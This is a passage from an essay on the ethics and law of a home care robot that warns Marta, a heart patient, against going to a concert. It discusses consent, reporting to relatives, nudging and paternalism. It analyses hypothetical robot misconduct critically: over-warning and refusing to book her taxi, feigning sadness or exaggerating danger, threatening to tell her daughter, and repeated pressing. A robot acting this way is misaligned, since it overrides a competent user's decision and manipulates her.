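Marta learns very little from the warning, although it sounds precise. She doesn't hear how large the risk is or how unsure the robot is about it. "Your heart data show" is misleading because her wrist readings contain nothing about concerts. "Dangerous" presents the robot's judgement about how much risk is acceptable as if it were a measurement. The robot also offers her only one alternative and doesn't tell her what to do if she falls ill.

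A better version uses the same invented estimates:

> "You had a heart attack three years ago, so an exciting evening may be a little riskier for you than a quiet one. If 100,000 people with your history stayed at home on Saturday evening, I'd expect about 2 of them to have a heart attack. If they all went to the concert, I'd expect about 7, but that's a rough guess because nobody has measured this for concerts, and it could be as low as 2 or as high as 20. If you get pain or tightness in your chest, pain spreading to your arm, neck or jaw, or sudden breathlessness or sweating, call an ambulance straight away. Don't rely on your wrist monitor, because it can't rule out a heart attack. If you've had any of these symptoms in the past few days, tell me now, because you'd need medical help today whether or not you go to the concert. If you go, take your tablets as usual, leave early enough that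 you don't have to rush, and sit down when you can. Bring your heart spray if your doctor has given you one, and tell someone with you about your heart. Would you like me to book the taxi?"

A cardiologist should check the medical advice before any robot uses it. The two risks have the same denominator, so Marta can compare 2 with 7 directly. The range is meant to keep her from taking the 7 too seriously. The symptoms could matter more than either number, because she can use them to decide when to get help, both at home and at the concert.

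The robot could add that it would prefer her to stay at home, and say why. Similarly, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says in guidance quoted by the UK Supreme Court in *Montgomery* that doctors may recommend the option they think best but mustn't put pressure on the patient to accept it.

The better warning would take well over a minute to read aloud in one go, and Marta might stop listening halfway through. The judges in *Montgomery* expected a dialogue that the patient can follow, and they thought neither a flood of technical information nor a signature on a form could replace it. The robot could give her the two numbers, let her ask questions, and then go through the symptoms. It could also check her understanding by asking what she would do if her chest began to hurt during the first song.

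Warnings can also do harm. In the nocebo effect, people who expect a symptom develop it or find it gets worse. A long list of heart symptoms might leave Marta anxiously checking her pulse all evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers who discuss the problem would withhold some information where the effect is severe, predictable and unavoidable. That might justify leaving out minor symptoms, but it would hardly justify leaving out chest pain, which she needs to act on quickly.

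Marta may not want to hear any of this. *Montgomery* doesn't oblige doctors to discuss risks with a patient who has made clear she would rather not, and Liedo holds that users of assistive robots have a right not to know. The robot should therefore ask her, on an ordinary day, which risks she wants to hear about. She might choose to hear about urgent symptoms but not about small risks from things she enjoys. If so, the robot would say nothing about the concert unless her condition changed.

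### Why agreeing once isn't enough

Marta presumably accepted terms and conditions when the robot arrived. These may have mentioned "health monitoring" and "personalised advice", which she may have taken to mean reminders to take her tablets. If a later software update lets the robot judge her social plans, the terms might legally cover the new function, even though she didn't have it in mind when she agreed.

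Iris Loosman, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, discusses this problem for health apps that try to change people's behaviour in a chapter of *Aging between Participation and Simulation* (Haltaufderheide, Hovemann and Vollmann, 2020). Her argument applies at least as well to a robot. She borrows a distinction from the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp. Consent is "effective" if it satisfies an institution's rules, for example because the user ticked the right box. It is an autonomous authorisation only if the user substantially understands what she is allowing, and allows it intentionally and without being controlled by others.

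Loosman imagines a doctor who hands a patient a book of terms and conditions, leaves the room and waits for a signature. When the patient later discovers that she missed a detail affecting her favourite hobby, the doctor tells her that she consented. Loosman argues that nobody would accept this in a clinic, yet users of health apps are expected to.

Even a user who read every word couldn't foresee everything she was agreeing to. Her goals may change after she has lived with the system for a while, and the system may also change as it collects data and learns which prompts work on her. Loosman therefore proposes spreading consent over time. The user should be able to start with a small decision and receive further requests later, as she learns from using the system and as what it does changes.

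For Marta, the robot's first request for consent might cover only her pulse and tablets. After a month, once she has seen what the readings look like, the robot could ask whether she wants alerts about irregular rhythms. Before it first commented on an outing, it would explain that it can now estimate how her plans might affect her heart, and ask whether she wants it to. It would ask again before sending anything to a new person.

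One objection is that people who face constant requests stop reading them. Loosman replies that the requests should be better as well as more frequent, with materials that help the user decide. She also discusses legal scholar Bart Custers's proposal that consent should expire after a set period, so that the company has to ask again, but notes that renewal could easily become one more box to tick. She offers no finished design and says the idea needs empirical testing. A designer could limit the number of requests by asking about each new kind of inference rather than each inference. Marta would then decide once whether she wants advice about outings, instead of deciding before every concert.

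She must also be able to change her mind. Under the ordinary rules of informed consent, a competent patient's current refusal outweighs her earlier consent, even if she gave it repeatedly. It is harder to say whether she can bind herself in advance by asking the robot to stop her later.

### May the robot tell her daughter or her doctor?

Suppose Marta goes to the concert and the robot messages her daughter that Marta ignored a health warning. Even if Marta had agreed to some messages, she might not have agreed to this one. An instruction like "Tell my daughter if something is wrong with my heart" covers a medical event, but doesn't obviously cover a decision Marta made while nothing was wrong.

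Liedo thinks that sharing health information can support a user's autonomy, since other people can help her understand her condition. But Liedo says the information must be strictly relevant to the user's health care and go to the relevant people, and the user must trust them and take an active part throughout. Liedo also recommends giving the user a high level of control over what relatives and health professionals receive. A message sent to Marta's daughter without Marta's knowledge doesn't meet the requirement that the user take an active part, however much Marta trusts her daughter.

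Her doctor has a better claim to some of this information. A new irregular rhythm could change Marta's treatment, so the robot would have good reason to ask whether it may pass the readings on. A cardiologist would learn very little from hearing that she went to a concert. Under the General Medical Council's guidance on confidentiality, doctors should usually accept a competent patient's refusal to let them share information, even if refusing puts her, but nobody else, at risk of death or serious harm. It would be odd to give a robot more freedom to talk about Marta than her doctor has.

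The wording of a message can also affect how people see her. In *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020) describe an experiment they ran with a colleague, in which participants saw a robot summarise a patient's progress for a health professional. Participants judged the patient to be more competent, honest and self-disciplined when the robot stressed the patient's choices and difficulties than when it stressed how well the patient had complied with the treatment plan. The scenario was invented, so the result doesn't show that real doctors would treat anyone differently. Still, "Marta ignored the warning" and "Marta considered the warning and decided to go" both describe what she did on Saturday, but the first makes her sound careless.

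In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It is stricter about health data, which organisations may process only on certain listed grounds. A message that Marta went out against advice about her heart would probably count as health data, because it reveals that she has a heart problem. One of the grounds is her explicit consent, which she can withdraw at any time. Another covers health care provided by professionals with a duty of secrecy, so it might allow a clinic to receive her readings. Marta's daughter isn't her doctor, so the company behind the robot would normally need Marta's explicit consent before sending her daughter this kind of information.

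The GDPR also allows processing to protect someone's vital interests if she is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Medical ethics has a similar principle for emergencies, called presumed consent, under which doctors assume that an unconscious patient would agree to treatment unless they have reason to think otherwise. If Marta collapsed in her kitchen, the robot could tell an ambulance crew about her heart attack and call her daughter. But her consent would be meaningless if the robot treated every small risk as an emergency. Neither exception applies on Saturday afternoon, when she is putting on her coat and can say no.

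Marta's daughter might also ask the robot directly whether her mother went out. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz point out that such a robot may serve relatives and health professionals as well as the user, which raises questions about who owns it, who controls it and what it owes each of them. Paying for the robot doesn't entitle the daughter to know how Marta spends her evenings, though she may feel that it does. The robot could reply that she should ask her mother.

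The prospect of a report can pressure Marta even if the robot never sends one. Suppose it tells her, "If you go, I'll have to let your daughter know." Most philosophers define coercion roughly as getting someone to agree by threatening to make her seriously worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. Marta is entitled to keep her Saturday private, so a report would leave her worse off than she ought to be. Whether she would be seriously worse off depends on her daughter, who might shrug or might start looking at care homes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medical practice is stricter than this definition and treats even a threat of slight pain as invalidating consent. By that standard, the robot's remark is unacceptable however her daughter would react.

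The threat can also be implicit. Patients sometimes agree to join their own doctor's study because they fear worse care if they refuse, even though the doctor has never suggested this, and many ethicists doubt that such consent is voluntary. Marta might stay at home because she has noticed that her daughter always seems to know where she has been. The robot should tell her plainly what it reports, and to whom, well before any disagreement arises. A reminder that the reports are on is useful if she can switch them off, but if she can't, a reminder just as she reaches for the door works as a threat, even if the designer didn't intend one.

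Reporting could also make the robot worse at protecting her health. Liedo notes that older people may change their behaviour when they know a camera or robot is monitoring them. Marta could leave her wrist monitor at home on Saturday, and then nobody would have readings if she fell ill. If she expects her daughter to hear about everything, she may also stop telling the robot about chest pain.

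## How hard may the robot press its advice?

Marta has heard the warning and says she is going anyway. The robot could book the taxi or try to change her mind. Philosophers commonly distinguish rational persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion. The robot could attempt any of these with little more than its voice and its taxi app.

| Kind of influence | In Marta's case | How it works |
|---|---|---|
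| Rational persuasion | The robot states the risk and explains why it would prefer her to stay in | She weighs the reasons |
| Nudging | It proposes a seat near the exit, or mentions the livestream before the taxi | She tends to take the option that comes first or needs least effort |
| Manipulation | It feigns sadness or exaggerates the danger | She acts on guilt or a false belief |
| Coercion | It refuses to call the taxi she depends on | She gives up because she has no acceptable alternative |

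A nudge predictably shifts people's choices by changing how options appear, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. A robot that refuses to call a taxi the user depends on removes an option, so its refusal is not a nudge.

The robot could manipulate Marta without lying by frightening her with a true figure, such as a tripled risk, and leaving out how small the risk is. Some appeals to emotion aren't manipulative. If Marta's daughter looks worried because she is worried, Marta learns something true. But a robot's drooping head is programmed, and it misleads Marta if she comes to believe that she has hurt the robot's feelings. One useful test is whether an appeal would still sway Marta if she understood how it worked. An honest risk figure would, but feigned sadness probably wouldn't.

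Researchers have written little about how hard a robot may press its advice. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications on robots in health care, education and homes. They list manipulation among the concerns and control among the values, where control means that the robot doesn't constrain or force the user. Only one of the publications had manipulation as its main topic.

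### Is a nudge still acceptable after she says no?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for nudges in *Nudge* (2008). They argue that people often choose badly by their own standards because they put things off, stick with the default or are swayed by how a question is worded. Someone also has to arrange the options. A cafeteria manager must put some dish at the front of the counter, and more people will take that dish. Since no arrangement is neutral, Thaler and Sunstein would choose one that leaves people better off by their own judgment, provided that they can still easily choose something else.

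Marta's robot can't avoid arranging her options either, because it has to mention the taxi or the livestream first. But Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), object that some nudges work by exploiting flaws in people's decision-making. Such nudges leave a person all her options but weaken her control over her choice, because the choice partly reflects the nudger's tactics.

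A nudger may also be wrong about what is good for someone, and Marta's robot easily could be, because it has data only about her heart. Its nudges are less open than those of a cafeteria, where every customer sees the same counter. The robot could learn that Marta gives in more easily when she is tired and raise the subject then, with nobody else there to notice.

Nudges may do less than their supporters hope. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) that trials run by two large American nudge units increased the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. An effect that small can be worthwhile for a government writing to millions of people, but a nudge that weak from a robot would rarely change what its user does.

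Before Marta answers, the robot has to guess what she would judge best, and given her history, it is reasonable to mention the livestream first. Her refusal gives the robot much better evidence of what she wants. The robot may still suggest a seat near the exit, because that helps her carry out her decision a little more safely. Bringing up the livestream again is an attempt to reverse her decision, which is hard to defend by Thaler and Sunstein's own standard of what she judges best.

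Repetition also makes refusing more of a burden. If the robot suggested the livestream at every meal from Monday until Saturday lunchtime, Marta would have to refuse 17 times. Each refusal takes only seconds, but together they might be enough of a nuisance that the suggestions no longer count as nudges.

A defender of nudges could reply that her first answer may also have depended on the wording. Perhaps the word "dangerous" annoyed her so much that she stopped listening. That would be a good reason to explain the risk again more clearly, which is rational persuasion, but not to try another nudge.

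### How far can robots sway people?

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested what people do when a healthcare robot contradicts the user's memory. They showed each of 176 online participants (mean age 41) one of four videos. In each video, a family's robot announces that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the medication time as 5 pm. The researchers asked participants to imagine being the user and say when they would take the medicine. The robot's time was chosen by 113 participants and the user's by 53, while ten gave other answers.

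The robot explained itself and cited its records in half the videos, and only stated the time in the other half. The explanation did not significantly change what participants decided, but it changed who they blamed for the discrepancy. The share who thought the user had made a mistake, such as misremembering the time, was 50% without the explanation and 22% with it. Another 35% of those who heard the explanation thought somebody else had changed the robot's information. Of the 35 participants who blamed a fault in the robot, 16 would still have followed its advice.

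Wang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to trust robots too much. But the video doesn't establish which time was right, and trusting a stored schedule over someone's memory can be sensible. The memory in question was also a fictional user's, not the participants' own. Because the disagreement was about a fact, the study is more relevant to whether Marta would believe the robot's risk figure than to whether she would let it decide what a concert is worth. It also suggests that people may doubt themselves when a robot gives no explanation.

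*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to a disagreement about values. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhat robots, which are talking heads with projected faces. In each of 21 trials, participants chose which of two words better described a set of images representing a human value. By design, both words fitted the images about equally well. After the robots gave their answers, participants could keep or change their own.

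Between rounds, the robots described pictures. One, which the researchers called value-aware, related them to human experience. For example, it said that a picture of a parent and child made it think how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other talked about the pastel colours. Most participants (82%) could tell which robot was value-aware, and they rated it more loyal, but they didn't follow it significantly more often.

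| Who disagreed with the participant | Trials in which she changed her answer |
|---|---|
| Neither robot | 0% |
| Only the value-aware robot | 2.8% |
| Only the other robot | 1.0% |
| Both robots | 22.7% |

The low figures for a single robot are only partly reassuring. Whenever one robot disagreed with a participant, the other took the participant's side, and Marta has no second robot to agree with her. If her daughter repeated the robot's warning, Marta would be more like the participants who had both robots disagree with them. But the sample was small and young, and nothing important depended on the answers. Pusceddu and colleagues also note that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people conform to groups of robots, and that younger participants seem to conform more.

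Robots can also influence what people do. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a small experiment, a robot suggested that participants shift resources towards the option they had given the least. Participants complied in 22 of 36 attempts, most often in a scenario about nutrition. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot towards an exit, although half had just seen it navigate badly. Fear and the lack of time to think may explain much of that result, so it may not apply to Marta, who has all week to decide.

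A robot's body may add to its influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites health care research in which people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and were more likely to follow its instructions. It also cites studies that found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual version of it or a smart speaker. The systematic review *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes robots that move closer to users or hold their gaze while trying to persuade them, and one that pointed to a glass of water while suggesting a drink. Pointing at the water makes the suggestion easier to act on, but moving closer puts pressure on users without giving them a reason to follow the advice.

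None of these experiments tested a robot that keeps pressing an older person to give up something she has decided to do. They show that robots can change some people's answers and actions, at least briefly, but they don't show how Marta would react by Thursday.

### Reactance and alarm fatigue

Pressure can make a person less likely to follow advice. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it, often by doing what they have been told not to do. He called this reactance. In *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005), James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested health messages on students and concluded that reactance is a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. If Marta were half inclined to stay at home, being told that she mustn't go to the concert might make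 her go.

Artificial agents don't always provoke this reaction. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), virtual four-legged creatures tried to influence people in tasks involving rubbish, feeding and smartphone use. Average reactance was between 1.81 and 2.88 on a seven-point scale for every form of persuasion. But Marta cares more about the concert than most people care about throwing away rubbish, so she might react more strongly.

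Even if Marta stays calm, she may stop listening. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Staff who hear too many unimportant alarms respond more slowly to important ones, or miss them. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms checked, nearly 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly when they had faced more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

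Marta would hear far fewer alarms than a nurse, but she also has no professional duty to respond. The robot would raise about 21 alarms a year, as worked out earlier. If it gave each one three times, she would hear more than 60 a year and might learn to ignore even the few that were right.

### Why makers have reason to over-warn

A company may want its robot to warn more often than the user would. Let *p* be the chance that an evening is dangerous, *M* the cost of missing a dangerous evening and *F* the cost of a false warning. The expected cost of staying silent is *pM*, and that of warning is (1 − *p*)*F*. Warning is therefore cheaper whenever

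*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

Suppose Marta thinks a missed warning is 50 times as bad as a false one. Her threshold for a warning is then a 1 in 51 chance of danger, or about 2%. By the earlier figures, the chance of danger is about 15% when the monitor raises an alarm and 0.11% when it doesn't, so she would want a warning only after an alarm.

The company has different things to lose. A missed warning may bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, whereas a needlessly lost evening annoys a customer at most. If the company treats a missed warning as 1,000 times as bad for it as a needlessly lost evening, its threshold for warning falls to just under 0.1%. It would then do best to warn Marta every evening, even when the monitor has found nothing.

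The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will affect these costs because it makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software, even if they weren't careless. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date set by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). The 1985 directive still governs older products, though a software update that substantially modifies an older robot could bring it under the new rules. Each member state must pass its own law. By June 2026, only Hungary had done so and ten other countries had published drafts, according to the law firm Jones Day's commentary *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

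Under the text adopted by the Council of the EU, if a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so is one factor in deciding whether it is defective. Marta's robot does other things too, but its heart warnings serve a similar purpose, so a missed warning could count as a defect. Compensation covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost evening. Marta might have a claim under contract or consumer law, though few people would sue over one concert.

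The company's legal risk may be smaller than it fears. A court might decide that the public isn't entitled to expect a warning about an added risk of 1 in 22,000. Marta would also have to prove that the defect caused her injury. If the technology made this excessively difficult, a court would presume the link once she showed that it was likely. The company could still challenge that presumption, for example by arguing that she had ignored earlier warnings and would have ignored this one too.

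Suppose the robot gives Marta an accurate warning, but she disregards it and has a heart attack at the concert. If nothing was wrong with the robot, the company isn't liable under the directive. If a defect contributed to the harm but Marta was also at fault, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. The directive's example of negligence is failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. It doesn't specify whether ignoring advice counts. Going to a concert despite a very small risk hardly seems negligent, but ignoring clear advice to call an ambulance for chest pain might be.

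The company can't avoid liability to an injured user by making her press "I accept the risk", because the directive doesn't let a contract limit or exclude that liability. A warning supplied with a defective product doesn't make the product safe either. Warning too often could even weaken the company's defence. If Marta ignored a correct alarm after 18 false ones, a court might be less inclined to blame her. She could also argue that a robot whose alarms are usually false doesn't work as it should.

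### Rules on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

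A robot that pretended to be sad to keep Marta from going to a concert might impair her decision without breaking this law, because missing one concert probably isn't significant harm. If it did the same every weekend until she stopped seeing her friends, the case that it had broken the law would be much stronger.

Technical standards are less advanced. In June 2017, IEEE, an international engineering association, approved work on its *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*. The standard would set out how organisations should design, monitor and evaluate systems that subtly influence behaviour, and would require them to document the steps they had taken to prevent harm. It was still a draft in August 2026, and it isn't in a list of standards approved between June and September published by the association's standards body (IEEE SA, 2026).

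The project also uses the word "nudge" very broadly. One IEEE description of nudges covers "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations", so even feigned sadness would count. A company's promise that its robot will "only nudge" may therefore rule out very little.

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), published in June, is relevant to a robot's feigned sadness, but it is a recommendation and covers general-purpose AI systems that act as partners. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft international standard on AI-enhanced nudging, would add guidelines and requirements for responsible design. Like most technical standards, it would generally be voluntary unless a law or contract required companies to follow it.

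### Should the robot ask once more?

A second question can catch a mistake. Marta may have misheard the warning, or said no while she was looking for her keys. Asking again takes a few seconds, but she can't undo a heart attack that a clearer explanation might have helped her avoid. Some people in care homes want a robot to try to motivate a resident before it accepts a refusal. Marta's robot could ask, "Is there anything about the risk I should explain better?" That would be better than "Are you sure you wouldn't rather watch from home?", which only asks her to reconsider.

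If Marta has already understood, though, a second request gives her no new reason to stay at home. It can work only by wearing her down or making her uncomfortable about refusing. The robot would have an unfair advantage, because it never gets tired or embarrassed and she can't easily get away from it in her own home. She might also stop telling it her plans, or pay less attention to a later warning that mattered.

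The robot should therefore ask again only if it has reason to doubt that she understood. Suppose she says, "I know there's a small risk, but I've waited years to hear her sing." She has shown that she understands the risk and explained why she accepts it, so the robot should stop pressing her and book the taxi. It should raise her health again only if something changes that she wasn't considering when she said no, such as chest pain on Saturday morning.

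## When may a competent adult's choice be overruled?

Booking the taxi treats Marta's decision as final. Some philosophers think a carer could be right to stop a person even after she understands and accepts the risk, and the law lets carers restrain some people for their own good. The philosophers and legislators had human carers in mind, so suppose Marta's daughter or a paid care worker is in the hallway instead of the robot.

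### Mill and the unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against overruling a competent adult's choice. Under Mill's harm principle, society may restrict her liberty only to prevent harm to others. If her conduct affects only herself, other people may advise her, argue with her or keep away from her, but they may not force her.

Mill argues that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. He thinks this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. If the harm is only possible, though, others may only warn him, since he alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed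 to reflect properly.

Marta has already heard the warning, and the harm is very unlikely. If her daughter grabbed her arm because she thought Marta hadn't heard it, the daughter would have to let go once she learned that Marta had. Marta may be excited about the concert, but she made her decision days ago and can explain it, so Mill's exception doesn't cover her.

### When is a choice voluntary enough?

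The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's example into a general test. *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* calls a choice fully voluntary if the person knows all the relevant facts, nobody is coercing her, and nothing such as drink, compulsion or strong emotion is clouding her judgement. Most choices fall short of this, so voluntariness is a matter of degree. Feinberg concludes that the state may stop someone from harming herself only if her choice is substantially non-voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. The rationale for this view, known as soft paternalism, is that a choice she didn't make voluntarily is as alien to her as a choice somebody else made for her.

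Suppose a policeman sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The policeman may use force to stop him, because hardly anyone would do such a thing voluntarily. A tribunal must then establish whether the man is calm, competent and free, so that the choice is really his. If it is, he may go ahead, however foolish the choice seems. The stranger the choice, the stronger the evidence the tribunal should require that it is voluntary, and going to a concert isn't strange at all, even for someone who has had a heart attack.

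A stop of this kind must also be short compared with what the person stands to lose. Two minutes at the door would be enough to check that Marta understood the warning. An hour's discussion could make her miss the first half of the concert, and if her daughter kept checking until it was over, the daughter would have prevented Marta from going.

Feinberg imagines a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient denies that it will harm him, he is mistaken about a medical fact, and the state may protect him from his ignorance. If he says he wants to harm himself, the request is so odd that others may presume something is wrong until he shows otherwise. Or he may say that the pleasure is worth the risk. Feinberg finds this answer the most troublesome, but he thinks the state could hardly declare the man's values unsound without taking on powers it would misuse. Marta gives the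 same kind of answer when she says she has waited years to hear the singer, and her risk is far smaller.

Feinberg also discusses how to tell whether a risk is reasonable. One of his examples is a heart patient who keeps working hard at his career because he hopes to achieve something important, even though he might live longer if he led a quiet life. Feinberg thinks anyone facing such a decision should weigh five things.

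| What to weigh | In Marta's case | Who is best placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | Going adds about 1 in 22,000, on the invented figures | Her cardiologist |
| How serious it would be | A heart attack, which could kill her | Her cardiologist and Marta |
| How likely she is to get what she wants | She will almost certainly hear the singer | Anyone |
| How much it matters to her | She has waited years for this | Marta |
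| Whether a safer way would do | A livestream might, if she would enjoy it as much | Marta |

Outsiders can't easily judge how much a goal matters to someone, so Feinberg would let the state consider stopping a person from taking a risk only if the risk is extreme and clearly unreasonable in the respects outsiders can assess. He adds that even a substantially non-voluntary choice deserves protection unless there is good reason to think it dangerous, so a drunk person may walk home along a safe road.

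Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* how Feinberg refined the test in his later book *Harm to Self*. A choice must be "voluntary enough", and the more grave and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. A sleepy "yes" might be voluntary enough to agree to a concert but not to dangerous surgery.

Arneson doubts that so much should depend on how voluntary a choice is. Some people like being impulsive and would resent anyone who made them stop and think. If Marta had been like that all her life, a snap decision might express her character better than a careful one, but Feinberg's test would still give the snap decision less protection.

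### The case for hard paternalism

Hard paternalists would sometimes stop a person whose choice is informed, voluntary and competent. Conly defends this view in *Against Autonomy*. She imagines a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he refused to believe her warning, she would grab his arm. She argues that many everyday choices are essentially like his, because people make predictable errors in reasoning that stop them from reaching their own goals. Informing people often doesn't help. About 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, although she thinks most of them wished they didn't. She would make cigarettes illegal.

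Conly wants to stop people from choosing bad means to the goals they already have, without telling them what those goals should be. She would interfere only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including the distress of the people affected.

Conly's most serious challenge to soft paternalism is that no clear line separates the informed from the uninformed. Motorcyclists who refuse to wear helmets usually know they are taking a risk, but they may not vividly imagine life after a severe injury. Conly thinks people spend most of their lives only "sort of" knowing such things. Marta could repeat the robot's figures perfectly without seriously thinking about what another heart attack would be like. If she most wants ten more years in her own home, and the prospect of a wonderful evening has pushed that out of her mind, stopping her might serve her own long-term aim.

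On the figures used here, though, keeping Marta at home fails Conly's own test. Carers would have to keep about 22,000 women like Marta at home to prevent one heart attack, and each of those women would lose her evening. Marta has already had a heart attack, so she can probably imagine another better than her daughter can. Conly is also defending laws passed by elected governments and explicitly doesn't recommend that individuals interfere in each other's lives, so her argument gives Marta's daughter little support.

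Opponents of hard paternalism also argue, as a matter of principle, that choosing for oneself is valuable even when one chooses badly. Gerald Dworkin, in his review of Conly's *Against Autonomy*, reads Mill as holding that liberty is part of what makes a human life good. Conly replies that if liberty is valuable, it may make sense to restrict it sometimes so that people have more of it overall. Dworkin answers that a person can honour a value without trying to maximise it. Someone who takes promises seriously, for example, doesn't break one of her own to get two other people to keep theirs.

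Dworkin also points out that some people value other things more than their health. He mentions cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and the American judge Robert Jackson, who ignored warnings that he would die sooner if he kept working. These people needn't have made any error in reasoning. Dworkin concedes that such cases aren't typical, and he doesn't claim that interference is always wrong.

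Whoever interferes may also be mistaken. Thaddeus Pope defends hard paternalism under seven conditions, but one of the four strongest objections he lists is that a person is the best judge of her own interests. Conly answers that people judge more accurately when they aren't facing the temptation themselves. That is plausible when the temptation is a cigarette, but Marta's daughter is tempted to be too cautious. She would blame herself if her mother had a heart attack at the concert, and probably wouldn't if her mother spent a dull Saturday at home.

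The remaining objection is that hard paternalism is disrespectful. Conly thinks that judging people's abilities accurately isn't disrespectful, and that letting a friend drink antifreeze out of respect for his choice would be cruel. *Against Paternalism*, an essay on a libertarian website, responds that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as caring about their welfare. The antifreeze example doesn't settle the matter, because the friend wants a sports drink. Even a soft paternalist would stop him from drinking something he never meant to drink, but Marta means to go to the concert.

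### What if the danger were grave and certain?

Suppose doctors knew that Marta would die if she went out on Saturday but would be perfectly safe if she waited until Sunday. The objection about mistakes would be much weaker, because nobody would be guessing about her heart. The value of choosing would also count less clearly against stopping her, because losing one evening would give her years in which to make other choices. The objection that stopping her is disrespectful would still apply if she understood all this and insisted on going.

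In his passage about the bridge, Mill leaves the decision to the individual when harm is possible but not certain, but he doesn't say what should happen when a fully warned person faces certain death. Feinberg interprets him as letting such a person cross. Feinberg's own position is stricter. According to *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), he regards a person's sovereignty over her own life as all or nothing, so it makes no difference how great the harm is or how little force would prevent it.

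Arneson calls this kind of absolutism fanaticism. He argues that every right covers some trivial cases, as the right not to be robbed covers a spare shirt button. A seat-belt law and a government that dictates everyone's religious life are both paternalistic, but the seat-belt law barely restricts anyone. Arneson thinks others should interfere when the interference is slight and the person stands to lose something enormous.

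The two views would often lead to the same action. Feinberg would also stop a woman walking towards certain death to hear a concert, because hardly anyone would do that voluntarily. He and Arneson would disagree only if she provided very strong evidence that her choice was voluntary, in which case Feinberg would let her go. Arneson's view seems more plausible if she would otherwise have decades to live, and less so if she were already dying and wanted to hear the singer one last time. His view offers no reason to stop Marta, because her added risk is tiny.

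### Capacity under English law

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, has rules that resemble soft paternalism. A carer must assume that an adult has the capacity to make a decision unless there is proof that she lacks it. She lacks it only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her decision.

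The test applies to one decision at one time. Marta might be unable to manage complicated investments but able to decide how to spend Saturday. Nobody may conclude that she lacks capacity merely because of her age, her appearance or a diagnosis. Before reaching that conclusion, a carer must take all practicable steps to help her decide.

No one may treat Marta as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Without this rule, a carer could conclude that she is confused just because she ignores medical advice. An odd decision can still be a reason to check how she reached it, but the check ends if she understands the risk and explains why she accepts it.

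The Act allows people other than doctors to make this assessment. Anyone who acts in connection with another person's care must take reasonable steps to establish whether she lacks capacity, and must reasonably believe that she lacks it and that what they are doing is in her best interests. The Act then protects them from liability as if she had consented. On Saturday evening, the care worker at the door would have to make the judgement herself, though she could ring a doctor if she was unsure. If the dispute went to court, it would be decided on the balance of probabilities. A robot could help by asking Marta to explain the risk in her own words and telling the care worker if Marta seemed muddled. However, a wrist monitor can't measure how well Marta weighs information. The Act protects a person who forms a reasonable belief, so it may not cover a robot that acts alone.

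Being a relative doesn't give Marta's daughter any extra power to keep her in. Marta could sign a lasting power of attorney, a document that authorises someone else to make decisions for her, but it wouldn't let her daughter restrain her while she had capacity.

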